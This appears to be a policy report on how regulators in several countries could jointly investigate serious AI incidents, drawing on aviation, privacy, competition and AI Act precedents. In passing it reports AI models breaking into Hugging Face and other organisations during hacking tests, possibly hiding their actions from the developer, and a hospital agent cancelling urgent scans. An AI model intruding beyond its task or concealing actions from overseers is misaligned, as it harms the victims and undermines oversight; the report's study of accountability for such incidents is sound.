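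This procedure broke down after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The Boeing 737 MAX 8 went down six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Ethiopia ran the investigation. The NTSB took part because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States, and the BEA took part because it had read the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request.

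All three agreed that MCAS was central to the accident, but the NTSB and the BEA thought Ethiopia had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. The NTSB thought the pilots could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures in place at the time. The investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had hit it, while Ethiopia blamed an electrical problem dating from the aircraft's production.

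Ethiopia released its final report in December 2022. The report linked to an older version of the NTSB's comments instead of appending the latest ones. The NTSB published its comments itself on 27 December, and the BEA did the same in early January. Later that month the NTSB published further comments, because the final report contained findings about electrical faults that were not in the last draft the NTSB had seen.

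Each side had something at stake. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and both Boeing and the regulator that had approved the aircraft are American. Annex 13 gives states a right to append comments partly so that readers can judge such disputes for themselves, but the NTSB and the BEA had no practical way to make Ethiopia comply.

An AI inquiry could easily produce a similar dispute. In the hospital case, Californian officials might emphasise that hospital staff ignored warnings, while French officials blamed the developer's update. The authorities should agree in advance that each may publish its comments on the same day as the report. They should also allow a short second round of comments if the lead authority changes an important finding after circulating the draft. Ideally, someone other than the lead authority would publish the documents, so that the lead could not leave out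 a comment it disliked.

### When a case depends on another regulator's law

The four Canadian offices could mostly confine themselves to their own statutes. An authority has a harder task if its case depends on whether the respondent broke a law that another regulator enforces. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, faced this problem in its 2019 Facebook decision, which relied partly on the GDPR. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, challenged the decision, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority could find a breach of the GDPR.

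The Court answered in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) on 4 July 2023. It ruled that a competition authority may find that a company's terms break the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of a dominant position. However, EU law requires authorities to cooperate sincerely with each other, so the competition authority must take account of what the data protection authorities have done:

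- **They have already decided on the same or similar conduct.** The competition authority may not contradict them, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
- **They are still investigating, or the scope of their decision is unclear.** The competition authority must consult them and may have to wait for their decision.
- **They have not investigated.** The competition authority must still consult them if it believes that the conduct breaks the GDPR. It may continue if they raise no objection or do not reply within a reasonable time.

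The Bundeskartellamt contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities before deciding. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and did not object. The Court left the details for the national court to check, but it treated these contacts as a sign that the Bundeskartellamt had met its duty to cooperate.

A competition authority that finds a breach of the GDPR does not take over enforcement of the GDPR. It cannot impose a GDPR fine, and it uses the finding only in its reasoning about competition. The Court did not specify how long a "reasonable time" is, so the authorities in a joint inquiry should set their own deadline for replies.

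The judgment is about competition and data protection, but the duty of sincere cooperation is much broader. Suppose the developer of the hospital agent had advertised it as fully compliant with the GDPR. To decide whether the advertisement was false, the French consumer regulator would need to know whether sending patients' records to the wrong clinics broke the GDPR. It should ask the French data protection authority first. If that authority had already found the hospital, not the developer, responsible, the consumer regulator should not contradict it. It could still find that the developer had lied when it promised that a person checked every cancellation.

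The EU's AI Office could face the same problem. Under the AI Act, an incident can count as serious if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as the GDPR. If OpenAI's models had taken personal data from Hugging Face, the AI Office might have to consider whether this broke the GDPR before deciding whether OpenAI had to report the incident. It should then consult the data protection authorities, as the Bundeskartellamt did. The judgment does not bind American or Canadian authorities, so an inquiry that includes them would need a similar rule in its joint plan.

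### Choosing a format for the findings

Authorities can present their findings in three main ways.

| Format | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One report with separate conclusions | Authorities of the same type with similar laws | Every office has to wait for the slowest |
| Shared factual annex with separate decisions | Different types of regulator, or authorities in different countries | The decisions may appear months apart and emphasise different facts |
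| Majority report with a dissent | One body whose members vote under one law | Independent authorities cannot outvote each other on their own laws |

The Canadian offices chose the first format, but each issued the report under its own reference number. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, for example, published *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) as Investigation Report 26-03. The separate numbers make it clear that the offices made four separate legal decisions. If OpenAI persuaded a court to overturn Alberta's conclusion, that would not automatically overturn the other three.

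A single report makes it easy to see where the laws differ, but it can become unwieldy. The Canadian report is more than 120 pages long, and almost 50 of them are about consent because Quebec needed its own analysis alongside that of the other three offices. The offices also had to redact passages about OpenAI's agreements with data suppliers. With several types of regulator from several countries, the report would be even longer, and the authorities would have more trouble agreeing on what to redact.

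A majority report with a dissent suits a body such as the NTSB, whose board members vote on the findings and can attach a statement if they disagree. It would not have suited the Canadian offices, because the other three had no authority to decide what British Columbia's statute means. Authorities can still use dissents for disputes about facts, for example if one team of experts thinks a model hid its actions and another does not.

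For a serious AI incident, the shared factual annex is usually the best choice. The authorities write one account of what happened, and each uses it in its own decisions, on its own timetable. A safety body can contribute without taking part in decisions about blame, as long as the annex leaves out what witnesses told the safety body in protected interviews.

The annex should describe events in words that do not assume a legal conclusion. In the Canadian case, every office could have used the factual statement "OpenAI collected the posts and did not notify the people who wrote them". "OpenAI collected the posts without consent" would have caused trouble, because the four laws define consent differently. An annex on the Hugging Face intrusion should record the models' instructions, what the models did and what OpenAI's monitoring showed, without stating that they "deceived" OpenAI. California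 could then decide whether the models had used "deceptive techniques" under its law, and the AI Office could decide whether the intrusion was a serious incident under the AI Act.

The annex should also show whether investigators verified each fact themselves or are relying on the company's word. This would have prevented the difference between the federal and Alberta summaries of OpenAI's improvements. The company should be able to comment on the annex before any authority completes its decision, so it does not have to correct the same mistake several times. If the authorities still disagree about a fact, the annex should include both versions and the evidence for each, and the lead authority should not be able to remove either.

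## Coordinating remedies, fines and appeals

Regulators that agree on the facts may still impose unequal remedies. Each can impose only what its own statute allows, and the company can challenge each decision in a different court. In June 2025 the British and Canadian privacy regulators published joint findings on a data breach at 23andMe, a genetic testing company. The British regulator fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian regulator had no power to fine it.

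### The 23andMe breach

Between April and September 2023, an intruder used passwords stolen from other websites to log in to about 18,000 accounts at 23andMe. Many customers shared details with their genetic relatives, so those accounts exposed information about almost 7 million people. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), the Canadian and UK privacy regulators worked from the same written answers and staff interviews and sent the company one preliminary report. 23andMe withheld its forensic report and some incident logs on grounds of legal privilege, so both regulators' decisions lack that evidence.

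Both regulators found that 23andMe had protected its customers' data poorly and had left important facts out of its breach notices. The Canadian commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded and resolved" because the company had since improved. Britain's ICO fined the company, but CP24's *Joint investigation from Canada and UK says 23andMe failed to protect user* (2025) notes that Canadian law allowed no similar penalty. The breach affected about 320,000 people in Canada, roughly twice as many as the 156,000 in Britain. The British fine came to about £15 for each person affected there.

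It was also about half of what the ICO had first proposed. In March 2025 the regulator announced a provisional fine of £4.59 million, subject to the company's arguments about what it could afford, according to the ICO's *Statement on 23andMe investigation* (2025). 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in the United States the same month. The ICO may never receive even the smaller sum. Decision Marketing's *ICO waves white flag in battle to recover 23&Me fine* reports that the regulator has given up trying to collect it, citing a short note in a spreadsheet on the ICO's website.

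Forty-two US states investigated the 23andMe breach. Their claims in the company's bankruptcy led to damages of up to $18 million, and the company agreed to pay affected American customers $46.75 million, according to Slaughter and May's *The 23andMe cyber saga continues at a global scale*. A regulator that plans to fine a foreign company in financial trouble should find out early where the company's assets are and how to claim against them.

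The two privacy offices also wrote to the US official overseeing the bankruptcy, a step that did not depend on the power to fine. They insisted that anyone handling British and Canadian customers' data must follow both countries' laws, and they promised to send their findings to whoever bought the data. If an AI developer went bankrupt after an incident, a buyer might acquire its models and its users' conversations, and regulators could take the same steps.

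### Clearview AI in the courts

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database to police forces and other government bodies. Regulators have jointly investigated it twice. The four Canadian privacy offices that later examined ChatGPT opened the first investigation in February 2020, and British and Australian regulators opened the second that July.

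The Canadian offices reported in February 2021 that Clearview had collected people's images without consent and for an unreasonable purpose. They recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting Canadians' images and delete those it had. The federal office cannot issue orders, so it has to go to court to make a company comply. It is now doing so with Google in a dispute over search results, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*. The three provincial offices issued binding orders later in 2021, and Clearview challenged all of them.

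British Columbia's order required Clearview to make "best efforts" to delete the images. Clearview replied that compliance was "impossible", according to Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply with provincial* (2025). The claim had some merit, because a photograph seldom shows where the person in it lives. But in an Illinois settlement, the company had agreed to take steps to stop acquiring residents' facial data and block searches of it. It told the British Columbia commissioner that it could not take similar steps there but did not say why, according to Canadian Lawyer.

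Clearview has now lost in all three provinces, most recently in the Alberta Court of Appeal on 4 December 2026. *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court found a sufficient connection with Alberta because Clearview had sold its service there before July 2020 and had built a business that could not avoid collecting Albertans' images.

The lower court in Alberta had been less favourable to the commissioner. In 2025 it held that the province's narrow consent exception for publicly available information limited freedom of expression too much, and it struck out part of the definition, whereas British Columbia's Supreme Court had accepted its own commissioner's narrow reading of a similar exception. The Alberta order survived because the judge also agreed that mass surveillance for profit was not a reasonable purpose, even with public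 images, as Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta* explains. Regulators should base an order on two independent breaches where the evidence supports both, so that the order can stand if a court rejects one.

Britain and Australia also reached separate decisions after their joint investigation. Australia ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it held, but imposed no fine. Clearview appealed, then withdrew the appeal in 2023, and a year later the Australian regulator said it would take no further action. Britain's ICO fined the company £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice in May 2022 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

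The British appeals have been about whether the ICO had the power to act. Clearview won the first in October 2023, when a tribunal held that the law did not cover its data processing, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. The tribunal reasoned that Clearview served foreign police and security bodies. Two years later, the Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling and sent the case back to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, according to DAC Beachcroft. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on 19–21 October 2026.

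Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before the court, using a document from Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case:

- Does Clearview itself monitor people's behaviour?
- If not, is its work closely enough related to its customers' monitoring?
- If so, is that work exempt because the customers are foreign states?

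According to the charity, Clearview must lose if the answer to the first question is yes.

| Court or tribunal | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK First-tier Tribunal | October 2023 | Clearview won: the ICO had no power to act |
| Supreme Court of British Columbia | December 2024 | Order upheld |
| Court of King's Bench of Alberta | 2025 | Order upheld, but part of the consent exception struck out |
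| UK Upper Tribunal | October 2025 | ICO won on three of four grounds |
| Court of Appeal for British Columbia | February 2026 | Order upheld; Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April to hear an appeal |
| Court of Québec | 2026 | Regulator's finding that Quebec law applied upheld |
| Court of Appeal of England and Wales | Heard October 2026 | No judgment known by early December |
| Alberta Court of Appeal | December 2026 | Order upheld |

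The courts agreed on how Clearview's technology worked but differed on jurisdiction, because different facts mattered under their laws. The first British appeal depended on who Clearview's customers were, while the Canadian courts looked at where it had sold its service and whose images it had collected. A joint team investigating an AI developer should therefore record, for each country, who the customers are, where the developer sells its product and whose data it uses. Otherwise, one of the regulators may prove its facts but lose because it can't show that it has jurisdiction.

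The appeals have also been slow. More than four years after the British fine, no tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview broke the substantive rules. OpenAI retired GPT-4 about two years after releasing it, so an appeal that long could outlast the model it concerned. Vernier (2026) reported in *La CAI veut supprimer l’appel à la Cour du Québec* that Quebec's regulator wants to remove one stage by ending appeals to the Court of Québec and sending challenges directly to the Superior Court. Elsewhere, regulators could ask the court for temporary conditions while an appeal is pending, such as human approval of an agent's riskier actions.

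### Two mergers with different endings

Competition authorities have more experience of aligning remedies. In 2012 United Technologies, an American aerospace and engineering group, bought Goodrich, which made aircraft parts, for about $18 billion including debt. The two companies competed in aircraft electrical generators and engine controls. They gave waivers that let the US Justice Department, the European Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau discuss confidential evidence and possible remedies.

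On 26 July 2012 the American and European authorities approved the deal on condition that the companies sell the overlapping businesses. Canada was satisfied that these sales would also protect Canadian customers, so it did not need a separate remedy. The buyers of those businesses could then compete everywhere.

By contrast, regulators disagreed over Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocked it on 26 April 2023, and the European Commission approved it less than three weeks later. Both authorities worried that Microsoft would keep Activision's games away from rival cloud gaming services, which let people play over the internet without a powerful computer. Microsoft offered to license the games to its rivals for ten years. The Commission thought this would solve the problem and even help the market grow.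 The CMA thought the licences would not cover every way rivals might want to offer the games, and would need years of supervision.

In the United States, the FTC also opposed the deal, but it needed a court order to block the merger and failed to get one in July 2023. Microsoft then changed its offer by selling the cloud streaming rights outside the European Economic Area to Ubisoft, another games company. The CMA approved the new deal in October.

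Waivers helped in the Goodrich case, but they do not explain why the two cases ended differently, because authorities can share every document and still disagree about the future of a young market. The Goodrich remedy was a sale, which the authorities could check once and which worked equally well in every country. Microsoft originally offered a promise about its conduct over ten years, so each authority had to decide how far to trust it. Timing also mattered, because the CMA had announced its decision before the Commission accepted the licences.

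Many remedies for AI incidents resemble Microsoft's promise. If a developer promises to "improve its testing", one regulator may accept this and another may not. Regulators are more likely to agree on a measure they can verify in the same way, such as removing an agent's access to hospital booking systems. They should show each other their proposed remedies before any of them announces a decision.

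### When two authorities may punish the same facts

EU law limits how far fines can add up. Under Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, nobody may face criminal punishment twice for the same offence (*ne bis in idem*). Large regulatory fines can count as criminal punishment under this rule. The EU's Court of Justice explained how the rule applies to regulators in two judgments on 22 March 2022, *bpost* (C-117/20) and *Nordzucker* (C-151/20).

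Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost, the national postal company, €2.3 million over its system of discounts. A court annulled that fine after finding that the system did not discriminate as the regulator claimed. Meanwhile, the competition authority fined bpost €37.4 million over the same discounts, which it considered an abuse of a dominant position. The company argued that this second case was unlawful because the rule against trying or punishing someone twice for the same conduct can apply after an acquittal as well as after a punishment.

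The Court compares the actual events in the two cases, whatever name each statute gives the offence. If the events are the same and the first decision is final, a second punishment is lawful only under strict conditions:

- The law provides for both cases, and they pursue different, complementary aims.
- Clear and precise rules let the company foresee that it could face both cases and that the authorities would coordinate.
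- The authorities coordinate sufficiently and act close together in time.
- The penalties as a whole match the seriousness of the offences and go no further than necessary.

*Nordzucker* concerned a sugar cartel that the German and Austrian competition authorities had both pursued. They were enforcing the same EU ban on cartels, so they had the same aim and could not justify punishing the same facts twice. Austria could continue only if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria.

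Suppose an AI company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion leaves a server unprotected, and an intruder copies the weights of its most powerful model and 400,000 users' conversations. The data protection authority can fine the company up to €80 million (4% of turnover) for failing to secure personal data. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can fine it up to €60 million (3%) for failing to secure a model with systemic risk.

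The data protection authority fines the company €30 million in March, and the company does not appeal. The AI Office would have chosen €40 million if it had been acting alone. Both cases are about the same unprotected server, so it has to check the Court's conditions:

- **Aims.** The GDPR protects people's data, and this part of the AI Act protects society from the misuse of powerful models. The aims are different and complementary, so this condition is probably met.
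- **Foreseeability.** The company could read in both laws that it might be fined. It is less clear that it could foresee coordination. Article 99 of the AI Act tells national authorities to consider other fines for the same conduct, but Article 101, which governs the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, has no such instruction. A published agreement between the AI Office and the data protection authorities would help.
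- **Coordination.** If the AI Office uses the shared evidence and decides by September, it has a good case. If it starts again from nothing and decides three years later, it probably does not.
- **Total.** Suppose the evidence justifies €50 million for the whole failure. The AI Office should then add €20 million. If it added €40 million, the total of €70 million would still be below the two maximum fines combined, but it would be too high for what the company did.

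If the company also hid the theft from the AI Office, that would be a separate act. The AI Office could add a fine of, for example, €5 million for failing to report the theft, and this would not punish the company twice for the same act.

The answer would change if the French and German data protection authorities both wanted to fine the company under the GDPR, because their aims would be the same. If the French authority had already punished the loss of all 400,000 users' conversations, the German authority could not fine the company again. If the French decision covered only French users, the German authority could argue, based on *Nordzucker*, that it was punishing different facts. The GDPR's rules on lead authorities are meant to avoid this problem.

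The rule does not prevent an authority from ordering a company to fix its security, because such an order is not a punishment. It also does not stop authorities outside the EU from imposing their own fines. Since 2018, the US Justice Department has encouraged its lawyers to consider what a company is paying other authorities for the same misconduct, but this policy is guidance and gives the company no right to a lower fine.

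### Remedies for AI models

Regulators can order an AI company to do things that would make little sense in most other industries:

- **Retire the model.** This stops further harm from the company's own service. It does little if the company has already published the weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model.
- **Retrain the model.** The company can leave out unlawful data or train the model to behave better. But the new version may have different faults, so earlier safety tests no longer apply to it.
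- **Delete data.** Deleting the training data does not remove what the model has learned from it. In 2021 the FTC therefore ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photographs as well as certain photographs themselves.
- **Halt tests.** This prevents an incident during a dangerous test, but it may also delay tests that would have found a fault before customers did.

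The Clearview orders show another difficulty, which is that a regulator usually has power only over its own residents' data, while a developer trains one model for the whole world. A company may be able to remove one province's images from a database, but it cannot reliably remove what a finished model learned from them. An order from one country could therefore require the developer to retrain the model for every country. Clearview argues that even deleting data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Other countries that rely on the model should have a chance to comment before a regulator makes such an order.

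Orders can also conflict with each other:

| Order | What it could obstruct | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Delete user data | A court case or investigation that needs it | Keep a sealed sample, with a date for deleting it |
| Retire the model | Tests to reproduce the incident | End public access but preserve the weights |
| Retrain the model | Checking whether the original fault has gone | Keep both versions and run the same tests on each |
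| Halt tests | Showing that a fix works | Allow supervised tests in an isolated environment |
| Monitor users more closely | A privacy order to collect less data | Store only alerts, and delete them after a short period |

The fourth conflict could arise in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI might need to run another hacking test to show the 15 state attorneys general that it could do so safely.

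### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A conflict over deletion has already affected millions of people. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that conversations users had deleted could contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

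OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promise to users that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October the court ended the general duty to save new data, with effect from 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order. If a user deleted a conversation about an illness in June, OpenAI could therefore have had to keep it for a lawsuit that didn't involve that user.

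The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase European users' data if it has a legal obligation to keep it, but the obligation must come from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American court order does not qualify. Another exception covers data needed for legal claims. It could apply to conversations that contained copied news articles, but it is much harder to argue that every deleted conversation was needed.

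The parties later fought over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A joint inquiry should start with a similarly limited request. It could ask for all the conversations that led to the incident, plus a random sample of others, and leave the company free to delete the rest. In the hospital case, the privacy regulator could order the wrong clinics to delete the patients' records at once, while an independent custodian kept one sealed copy. The custodian would need written instructions on who could open it and when to destroy it.

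### Aligning orders and fines

The regulators can appoint one monitor to check all the measures they have ordered. The company would pay the monitor, but the regulators should choose it and set its tasks. The monitor should send the same report to all of them at the same time, as OpenAI does with its quarterly reports to the four Canadian offices. In the 23andMe case, the company told the Canadian regulator in December 2023 that the intruder had taken raw DNA data, but did not formally tell the ICO until June 2024. It explained that the person responsible for notifying the ICO had been left off an email. A single mailing list that includes every regulator would prevent this kind of mistake.

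Each regulator must decide under its own statute whether the company has complied with the law, so the monitor should not make that decision. The monitor's contract should continue even if one regulator closes its case or loses an appeal. Otherwise, a successful challenge in one country could end supervision in the others.

Deadlines need similar care because one software change may have to satisfy several orders. Suppose the medical regulator gives the hospital agent's developer 30 days to add human approval of cancellations, and the privacy regulator gives the developer 90 days to correct how the agent sends records. The developer would have to test and release two updates. The regulators could instead keep the agent offline and set a single 60-day deadline for both changes. If patients need the agent sooner, the developer should make the urgent change first and test it separately.

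The regulators should compare their planned fines before any of them announces one. Each decision should list the other fines and explain how they affected the amount. This is especially important if a company could win an appeal against one of them. In the example above, the AI Office reduced its fine from €40 million to €20 million because the company had already been fined €30 million. If a court had annulled the €30 million fine on appeal, the company would have paid only €20 million for a failure that justified €50 million. The AI Office might not be able to raise its own fine afterwards without punishing the company twice. Waiting for the first appeal would be safer if it were likely to finish soon, but a long wait could break the Court's condition that the cases be close together in time.

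A regulator that cannot impose fines should negotiate before its partners settle, while the company still wants to resolve everything at once. It could seek an enforceable compliance agreement, as Canada did in the Ashley Madison case. If their laws allow it, its partners can help by making their settlements conditional on the company signing such an agreement.

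## Bodies and powers that could carry an AI inquiry

No existing body could run a full inquiry into a serious AI incident that crosses borders. The European Commission has strong powers over companies that develop general-purpose AI models, but it cannot offer a seat to regulators from outside the EU. Until January 2025, the United States had a board that studied major hacks, and some members of Congress want a new one that would cover AI. Regulators could also form a temporary panel like the one in which eleven agencies reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. That review took about six months.

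### Joint investigations under the EU AI Act

Article 74(11) of the AI Act provides for joint investigations by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI products comply with the Act. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 74* lets them propose an investigation with one another or with the Commission, but does not oblige anyone to join. The AI Office's role is limited to "coordination support".

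It also has two limits:

- The investigation must concern "specific categories of high-risk AI systems", such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring.
- Those systems must present a serious risk in at least two member states.

This wording suits a check on many similar products better than an inquiry into one event. The EU AI Act's Recital 160, which explains the provision, uses almost the same words and does not mention incidents either.

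The hospital agent that cancelled urgent scans would probably not qualify, because it harmed patients in Canada and France, and only France is a member state. It might meet the condition if hospitals in Belgium used it too, but the authorities would still have to show that a scheduling tool counts as high-risk.

Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed the requirements that authorities would check in a joint investigation. Standalone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation has until August 2028, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Until then, authorities can propose a joint investigation but have few high-risk rules to enforce.

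Article 74(11) will be more useful after those dates because it relies on Article 9 of the EU's general market surveillance regulation. Article 9 lets each market surveillance authority use what it learns from a joint activity in its own investigation of non-compliance. The partners must also publish their agreement, so the respondent would know who was taking part.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

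Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission powers over the companies that provide general-purpose models, including OpenAI. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not postpone them. Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act.

| Article | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
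| 88 | The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models; national authorities can ask it to act | The request must be necessary and proportionate |
| 89 | The AI Office monitors compliance and receives complaints | Only companies that build on a model have this right to complain |
| 90 | The scientific panel of independent experts can send a formal alert | It must suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
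| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and legal basis |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to the source code | The requested information was insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | The Commission can request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Safeguards against systemic risk require serious concerns arising from an evaluation |
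| 94 | The company has procedural rights, normally including at least ten working days to respond | The Commission can act sooner if the matter is urgent |

Article 92 is the most useful of these after an incident because it would let specialists test the model themselves. The Canadian privacy offices had no such access when they investigated ChatGPT. The Commission can also ask for source code without first exhausting other tests, which national authorities must do before requesting the code of a high-risk system. But the seven articles do not mention inspecting a company's premises or compelling its employees to give interviews. To learn why OpenAI's engineers set up the hacking test as they did, the AI Office might have to rely on the company's written answers, or on testimony an American authority had obtained.

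Withdrawing a model from the market under Article 93 achieves nothing if the developer has never released it, a gap that matters for the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission could still ask for better containment if the Act applies to internal testing, which is disputed.

National authorities can use Article 88 to ask the Commission for help with a product built on another company's model. If the hospital agent ran on such a model and counted as high-risk, the French market surveillance authority could ask the Commission to find out whether the model's developer had known about similar failures.

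None of these articles gives a non-EU regulator a formal role. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and Article 92 does not require them to be EU citizens. But a Canadian specialist appointed this way would work for the Commission, not for Canada. The Act's confidentiality rules let the Commission send some results abroad under a suitable arrangement. Unlike an accredited representative in an air accident investigation, however, the recipient would have no right to suggest or watch a test.

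### The American board that ended in 2025

The closest American precedent for an AI incident board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in February 2022 under an executive order. The board was modeled on the NTSB, and its members came from government agencies and private companies. It examined the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 breach of Microsoft Exchange inboxes, as Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* recounts.

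The board that investigated the Microsoft intrusion had no power to compel evidence, but it still concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In September 2023 the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a key that let them read customers' email. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Microsoft cooperated with the board, but a company that refused could have left it with little to report.

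The board also depended on the officials above it. The executive order required it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation that reached several federal agencies, but DHS assigned it the Log4Shell vulnerability instead, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds. In April 2023 DHS sent Congress a draft law, *To establish the Cyber Safety Review Board, and for other purposes* (2023), which would have given the board a basis in statute, but Congress did not pass it.

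On 20 January 2025 the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees with a single memo, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. One dismissed member said the review was at an early stage and that the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. Another former member expected any successors to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

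People close to the new administration called the dismissals normal after a change of government. But Daniel Cuthbert, who co-chaired a British government advisory board on cybersecurity, said the lost report would have mattered to many other countries (Computing, *Trump disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). Lawmakers including Senator Mark Warner asked the department to bring the board back (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). Replacing advisers may well be normal, but an investigative body should not lose all its members in the middle of a case. A successor needs a statute and fixed terms so that its members can finish an investigation the government dislikes.

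### Proposals in Congress

On 18 November 2026, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a proposal from members of both parties after a series of technology outages. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in September for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes its main features:

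- The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party.
- The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts.
- It would review near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight as well as actual hacks.
- It would work separately from enforcement and would not assign legal fault or liability.

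This is very close to the NTSB's structure, and it would correct the main weaknesses of the earlier board. It would also let the United States run safety investigations into AI incidents independently of the developers. Johnson points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now decide the scope, terms and timing of outside reviews. For example, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. A board with subpoena power could ask every developer for the records of a similar search.

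The bill's scope is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Three cases show where the limits might fall:

- **Hugging Face.** The board could act if the platform counted as critical infrastructure. This is arguable, because US policy treats information technology as a critical sector.
- **The visa applications.** Anthropic's model reached a federal website, but it submitted forms and did not break in. The State Department said its systems were never compromised, according to Hoefer.
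- **The hospital agent.** Health care is also a critical sector, but the agent cancelled the scans with access that the hospitals had given it. If the bill requires a hack, the board could not investigate even if patients died.

Congress should therefore define the board's cases by the harm or the uninstructed action, not by whether the AI system broke into something.

Warner's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would instead create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST to develop tests and good practice. The board would not investigate incidents, but two of the bill's provisions would help a body that did. NIST would set up a voluntary reporting system in which all reports about the same incident share one identifier, so authorities could immediately see that they were examining the same event. The government would also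 sponsor board members, including outside experts, for top-secret clearance. That would help an American board read classified evidence, but foreign officials could not normally get the same clearance.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). These requirements would complement a review board, which can investigate only if the evidence still exists.

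Another possibility is a regulator funded by the industry. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, to test the most advanced AI models before release. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar idea, according to Faegre Drinker. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members as a condition of membership, so an AI version might not need subpoenas to get them. However, both proposals are mainly about testing models, and the body would have to investigate the companies that fund it.

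A new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and any of these bills not passed by then will lapse. House Democrats want new security rules after the hacks by AI agents, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. A review board might appeal to both parties because it would not impose new rules on developers.

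### The White House task force

For now, the federal government's main response is the White House task force that told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Hoefer explains that in October the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA created separate channels to those agencies.

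A company could therefore report the same event to the task force, one or more of the agencies, and a state such as California. The government should at least assign all these reports the single identifier proposed in Warner's bill.

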